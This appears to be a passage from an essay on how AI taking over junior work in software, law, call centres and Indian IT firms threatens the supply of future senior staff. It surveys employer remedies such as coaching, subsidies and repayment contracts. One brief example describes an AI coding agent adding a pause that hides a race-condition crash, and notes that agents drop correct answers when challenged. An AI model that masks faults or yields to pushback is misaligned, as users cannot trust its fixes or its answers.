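Better AI leads to a worse shortage in that scenario because juniors hand all their work to AI, so none of them become senior, while AI takes over senior tasks no faster than before. An AI that improved at both junior and senior work would do less harm. The simulation also rules out AI that can do all of a senior's work. Vendors' models learn 10 percent of the remaining shared tasks each year, while 3 percent of those already learned become outdated, so AI's share of these tasks can never exceed 0.10/(0.10 + 0.03), or 77 percent.

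The simulation also assumes that people learn nothing from the work they do with AI, so a junior who gives AI a fifth of her tasks never gets past a skill of 0.8, which is below the senior threshold. The call center's results during breakdowns suggest that this is too pessimistic, and the paper acknowledges that it is a modelling choice. The simulation also fits the data on seniors poorly. It predicts that a firm will need 17 to 31 percent fewer seniors by mid-2026 than in 2022, but payroll records show senior employment holding steady or rising. The paper attributes this difference to growing demand and to firms keeping staff they no longer need.

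The dates are therefore not forecasts, but the simulation shows how a shortage could develop if AI improves faster at junior work than at senior work and juniors learn little from using it. The firm would save money for years before it lost any output.

An employer can decide whether to train juniors without knowing when AI will be able to do senior work. Suppose training a junior costs a firm $200,000 more than she earns for it, and lacking a senior later would cost it $1 million. Training her is worthwhile if there is more than a 20 percent chance that the firm will still need her as a senior. But this assumes she stays, so Becker's problem still applies.

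### If AI takes over only what people can check

AI may reach senior level in some tasks long before others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change.

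There is good evidence that AI does better at work with a clear score than at work without one. Kelly and colleagues cite Levent Alpöge's 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers, as an example of how far language models have come. The proof is in a form that lets a computer check every step. The same year, *IdeaTaste* found AI weak at choosing research ideas, which may take years to prove themselves. It is less clear that the gap is growing. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, Opus 4.5 lost 60 percent of its efficiency and the newer Opus 5.0 lost 51 percent. That comparison covers only two models and four problems, but it gives no sign that newer models depend more on having a clear score.

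If the gap lasts, AI will do part of senior jobs and people will do the rest. AI would find every clause in a contract that lets a supplier leave, and a partner would still decide whether the client should go ahead with the merger. Such decisions are hard for AI to learn, and take people years to learn, because their results are ambiguous and slow to appear. The profession might need fewer partners, but it would have to prepare them for its hardest decisions without much of the easier work that used to come first.

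The slow organisational change that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect could make a shortage more likely. A firm can decide to stop hiring associates in one budget meeting, and Hosseini and Lichtinger suspect that some firms did so before AI could do the work. Letting AI make a partner's decisions would take much longer, because clients, insurers and regulators would have to accept it. Firms that had already stopped training future partners could therefore still need them years after AI became capable of doing a partner's job.

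## What employers, professions and governments are trying

Software companies have to decide sooner than most employers whether to keep training juniors, because AI agents already do programming that used to need a whole team. In 2026 Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at Microsoft, led a rewrite of the software that runs GitHub's Copilot agent. Coding agents wrote most of the new version, which has more than 800,000 lines and is in a different programming language. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that the rewrite took about three and a half months, and that Toub put the AI bill at around $120,000 and his own time at three weeks. He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

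GitHub promoted the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that let other programs use it. No person read every line, which would have taken more than a year of full-time work at 300 lines an hour. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way.

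### What small bugs taught

GitHub's use of Copilot to rewrite the Copilot runtime in Rust probably took no work from juniors, because GitHub would not have attempted the rewrite before AI agents were available. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable without agents. The project also suited AI unusually well, since the old program showed what the new one had to do.

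The loss of smaller tasks to AI is clearer. Asana and Airbnb have used AI to move their automated tests to newer tools, a dull task that companies tend to put off. Engineer's Codex also urges companies to revisit their lists of minor bugs, arguing that an engineer who once fixed one in a week might now fix 10 or 20.

Companies often gave beginners minor bugs to fix. A beginner who has to correct a wrong date on an invoice must find the part of the program that prints it, work out where the date comes from, run the tests and learn how a change reaches customers. The correction may be a single line, but making it teaches her how the program fits together. Some minor bugs would otherwise have gone unfixed for years, so AI has not taken all of this work from juniors, but juniors lose the chance to learn from a bug once an AI agent has fixed it.

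When code takes less work to write, companies can also end up with more of it to maintain. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, is replacing the shared code behind its mobile apps with separate versions for different phones, because it considers the better performance worth the extra maintenance. Beginners could learn by doing that maintenance if the company doesn't give it to AI agents too.

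### Employers that cut hiring, and one that plans to triple it

The clearest statements about cutting junior jobs come from people who did not name their companies. Silicon Continent quotes the executive who had stopped hiring engineers below mid-level, and another whose start-up employed one data scientist for tasks that had required a team of 75 at his previous company.

Large companies have said less about juniors. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* cites Amazon's chief executive, who said in June 2025 that AI would shrink the company's corporate workforce in the coming years, and Salesforce, which said AI had reduced some of its hiring needs in engineering and customer service. Such statements show how managers explain smaller workforces to investors, but they are poor evidence of how many jobs AI has removed or who held them.

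In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. By May 2025, according to *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, its chief executive had said that cost-cutting had gone too far and lowered quality, and Klarna was reversing part of its cuts by recruiting people again. It wanted them for disputes and complex cases and kept AI on routine questions, so the jobs no longer included the easy work a beginner would start on.

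In February 2026 Nickle LaMoreaux, IBM's head of human resources, said the company would triple entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including hiring of software developers. She accepted that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had rewritten them. Junior developers used to spend 34 hours a week coding, according to Axios' *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that they will now do less routine coding and spend more time with customers, while human resources staff will step in when chatbots fall short instead of answering every question themselves.

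LaMoreaux's reason, as quoted by IBM, was that without new juniors "the well simply dries up" in three to five years. Tom's Hardware reports that IBM would then have to look elsewhere for experienced people, who cost more to find and take longer to learn how the company works. This is a reason to train juniors even if their early work earns the company little, especially where much of what they learn is specific to IBM.

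IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring but declined to say how many people it would hire, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, which cites Bloomberg. Tripling could mean going from 200 hires to 600 or from 2,000 to 6,000. IBM repeated the plan in June, but outsiders would need to know how many people joined and what they could do a few years later to judge the result.

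The new jobs may also teach different things. A developer who talks to customers learns what the software is for, and that kind of knowledge helped Maya, the restaurant accountant, catch ChatGPT's mistakes. But the developer gets less practice at finding out why a program fails. In a survey by IBM (2026), 71 percent of human resources chiefs said the most essential skill for their workforce was the ability to supervise, check and override AI's output. Only 29 percent of employees ranked judgment as important, although 60 percent worried that AI was eroding their skills. Employers seem to agree more about which skills they want from experienced staff than about how beginners will acquire them.

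### India's outsourcing companies

India's IT companies have long recruited graduates in bulk and trained them on routine work for foreign clients. *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) reports that the five largest companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025. New graduates accounted for 60 to 65 percent of the 2026 increase.

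The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people, so the increase since then is not clear evidence of a recovery. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsights, told Das that demand had not revived and that staff numbers were growing only in line with revenue, at 3 or 4 percent a year.

Net growth is also a poor measure of how many beginners get training, because it subtracts everyone who leaves. TCS aims to hire 25,000 graduates this financial year and Infosys 20,000, far more than the five companies' combined growth would suggest. TCS had made 25,000 offers by April and said any more would depend on demand (Malik, 2026, *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*). Its target was the same in November.

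India's biggest IT companies have cut graduate hiring sharply, and industry experts expect a shortage of experienced staff unless companies and universities do more to train people, according to CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026). Rajesh Varrier, who chairs Cognizant's Indian business, is more hopeful in Business Today's *Freshers are not disappearing, their jobs are changing* (2026). Both views could be right, since companies could hire fewer graduates and also change the work they give them.

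HCLTech now pays up to 1.8 million rupees a year to graduates with specialised skills and still recruits widely on campuses, as The New Indian Express' *HCLTech raises fresher pay for specialised skills as AI reshapes campus hiring* (2026) reports. The higher pay rewards students for arriving with skills the company would otherwise have to teach. Universities and families then bear more of the cost of training, and students whose colleges don't teach those skills are less likely to get the best posts.

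In call centers, the saving from replacing beginners may not last. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* cites industry price guides that put an Indian agent at 8 to 20 rupees a minute and a managed AI voice service at 4 to 9. But it also cites a forecast from the research firm Gartner that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 for each problem it resolves, more than many offshore agents cost. If that happens, companies may want beginners again when they have fewer experienced people to train them.

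### Senior engineers as formal coaches

Two Microsoft executives, Russinovich and Hanselman, want software companies to keep hiring beginners and accept that they slow a team down at first. Their paper, *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, proposes that each preceptor, a senior engineer trained to coach, take on three to five juniors for at least a year. According to LeadDev, the idea came from Hanselman's wife, who had been through such a program at a hospital as a student nurse.

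One of their examples shows what a coach would have to teach. A program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault that appears only when parts of a program run in the wrong order. The AI agent added a short pause, which could hide the crash in tests without removing the fault, so a beginner might well accept it. When the user challenged the change, the agent admitted that its reasoning was wrong. But agents also abandon correct answers when challenged, so a beginner can't rely on asking "are you sure?" The user later had the agent add pauses to trigger the fault reliably, so that it would be easier to study.

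Under the proposal, juniors would work on real products and help instruct the AI, find faults and review code, while the preceptor explained her reasoning aloud. The coding tool would have a beginners' mode that questioned and coached them before writing any code. Preceptors could read the logs of these conversations to find gaps in the juniors' understanding that they might not notice from good finished code. Juniors may ask fewer basic questions, though, if they know the person assessing them will read the logs.

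The employer would pay for all this, mostly in senior engineers' time, which AI makes more expensive. Suppose a senior engineer could produce $300,000 of work a year but spends a third of her time coaching four juniors. That costs $25,000 per junior. If AI triples her output, the same coaching costs $75,000 per junior. Employers may therefore become less willing to pay for coaching just when juniors need more of it.

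Finding enough coaches should be easier than employing the juniors afterwards. Russinovich and Hanselman say that teams commonly had about ten juniors for each lead engineer. Even with only four new juniors a year, a preceptor would coach 40 in a decade, many more than it takes to replace her. But a year of coaching does not make a senior engineer, and somebody has to employ those 40 while they gain the rest of their experience.

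The proposal appeared as a peer-reviewed opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026). The piece contains no results from a company that has tried the proposal.

### Six ways to replace lost practice

Coaching is one of several possible replacements for the work juniors used to do. Their costs differ mainly because only some produce work the employer can use.

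| Remedy | What the employer gives up | Obstacle it removes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | Speed on part of the work | Juniors hand over tasks before learning them | Toyota reported gains from manual lines, but had no comparison plant |
| Simulation or old cases | Time to build and update them | Live work is too risky, or AI does it | Pilots who had rehearsed instrument failures handled them no better in one study |
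| Checking AI's output | Little, if the checks are useful | Juniors have no useful work to offer | Needs a comparison with people who learned by doing the work |
| Paid coaching | Seniors' time | Seniors can work without juniors beside them | Young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues later wrote better code |
| AI that teaches | Some speed, because answers come later | AI does the learner's thinking | Hints instead of solutions prevented the harm to Turkish students' exam results |
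| Faster rotation | Time to settle into each team | One team offers too few kinds of problem | Some surgical residents got more practice in other departments, with weaker supervision |

Checking AI's output is the easiest of these for an employer to afford, but on its own it may be the weakest training. A junior who doesn't recognise a race condition will approve a pause in the code that hides it, and nobody will tell her she was wrong. She could start with old cases whose errors are known, so that she can be corrected, then do a small share of live work without AI, and then check AI's work under a coach. This follows Toyota's rule of learning by hand first, and it would cost less than keeping whole projects manual.

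Rotation is harder to judge. A junior who moves every few months sees more kinds of fault and more experts at work. But much of what she learns from fixing a bug is how one particular program fits together, and she may leave just as she begins to understand it.

In law and accounting, the evidence that AI is taking over junior tasks is stronger than the evidence that employers have found another way to provide the practice those tasks gave. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* reports that AI tools have reduced the research that paralegals and new associates do at large Indian law firms, but it gives no figures. In India, only a chartered accountant may certify a company's financial statements, even if AI drafted them. This rule protects the senior role, but the case of AccComp showed that legal responsibility does not ensure that anyone gets the practice the role requires.

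### Researchers who must explain their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to demonstrate separately that they understand the subject of their paper. The paper itself used to be good evidence of this, but according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field.

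Authors who submit a paper to STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference, must also submit a video explaining it, normally 20 to 30 minutes long. At least one author must appear on screen. AI can help with the slides but cannot give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors may use AI in the research if they disclose any substantial use. Each author can submit at most five papers, and the conference posts submitted papers publicly under the authors' names.

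The organisers wanted to limit weak papers and avoid speakers who cannot answer basic questions, so any training is a side effect. But the video addresses a problem that managers also face, since good work done with AI can hide how little the person understands. An author could have AI explain the proof and then rehearse the explanation. By the time she can describe the proof's main difficulties for 20 minutes, she has probably learned something, though a recording cannot show how she would handle an unexpected question.

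The method takes reviewers fairly little time. STOC lists 1,665 submissions. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 committee members if they divided them up. A law firm could do something similar on a smaller scale by having an associate spend five minutes explaining to a partner why a clause matters before it sends the AI's review to the client.

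STOC calls its new rules experiments and will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so it is too early to say whether the rules improve the papers or the talks. The rules have not kept submissions down, though there might have been even more without the five-paper limit. The two previous conferences each had about 800 submissions, and the committee had thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027.

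### Sharing the cost of training

An employer that pays for any of these remedies can still lose the trained person to a rival. Governments and industries can share the cost or reduce the loss.

Garicano writes on Silicon Continent that Singapore's SkillsFuture program refunds up to 90 percent of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. Even a smaller subsidy could change an employer's decision. If training a junior costs $200,000 and not having her as a senior would cost the firm $1 million, training her is worthwhile when there is at least a 20 percent chance that the firm will still need her. A subsidy covering half the training cost would lower that threshold to 10 percent.

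But some of the money goes to firms that would have trained people anyway. If a firm would have trained ten people and the subsidy persuades it to train two more, the government pays for all twelve. At $45,000 each, that is $270,000 for each extra trainee. A wage subsidy also doesn't cover the coach's time. And a certificate shows rival firms what the trainee can do, which makes her easier to poach. Garicano gives no figures on whether SkillsFuture has led firms to train more people.

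Training loans address trainees' lack of savings, the main obstacle in the 2026 version of Ide's model. A trainee could live on the loan while she earns little, or use it to pay an expert to train her. The risk is that, before she has repaid the loan, AI will become able to do the work she trained for. Australia and England already link student loan repayments to income, and a training loan on those terms would shift much of this risk to the lender.

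Garicano also suggests that competitors could train people together and share the costs. A firm that hired someone from a rival would then already have helped to pay for her training. But a voluntary scheme might not last, because firms would still be tempted to stay out and poach trained staff. Britain avoids this problem in construction by making firms above a certain size pay a training levy. A government that imposed a levy on AI-exposed professions would have to decide whether a start-up with three partners and no juniors should pay.

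A repayment contract involves only the trainee and the firm. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 training an analyst. She agrees to work for two years afterwards at $30,000 a year below her market salary, or to repay the balance if she leaves early. If a rival hires her after one year, she or the rival must repay the first firm $30,000. Armed forces make a similar bargain when they pay for a doctor's training in return for years of service. But the debt can trap a trainee in a bad job, and a firm that is sure of getting its money back has less reason to teach her well.

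| Arrangement | Who pays in the end | Obstacle it removes | Who loses if AI makes the skill worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage subsidy | Taxpayers and the employer | Juniors earn too little for the firm while learning | Taxpayers and the employer |
| Training loan | The trainee, from later pay | Trainees have no savings | The trainee, or the lender if repayments depend on income |
| Industry scheme | All the firms that contribute | Rivals hire away trained staff | The contributing firms |
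| Repayment contract | The trainee or her next employer | Trainees cannot commit themselves to stay | The trainee if she still owes the money, otherwise the firm |

The last column matters more now than it did for earlier apprentices. Garicano says any solution has to work even if AI keeps improving, and someone who signs a contract in 2026 cannot know which of her skills will still be scarce in 2030. The contract could cancel her debt if the firm dismisses her or gives her work to AI. The firm would then bear the risk, which seems fair because it decides what to automate.
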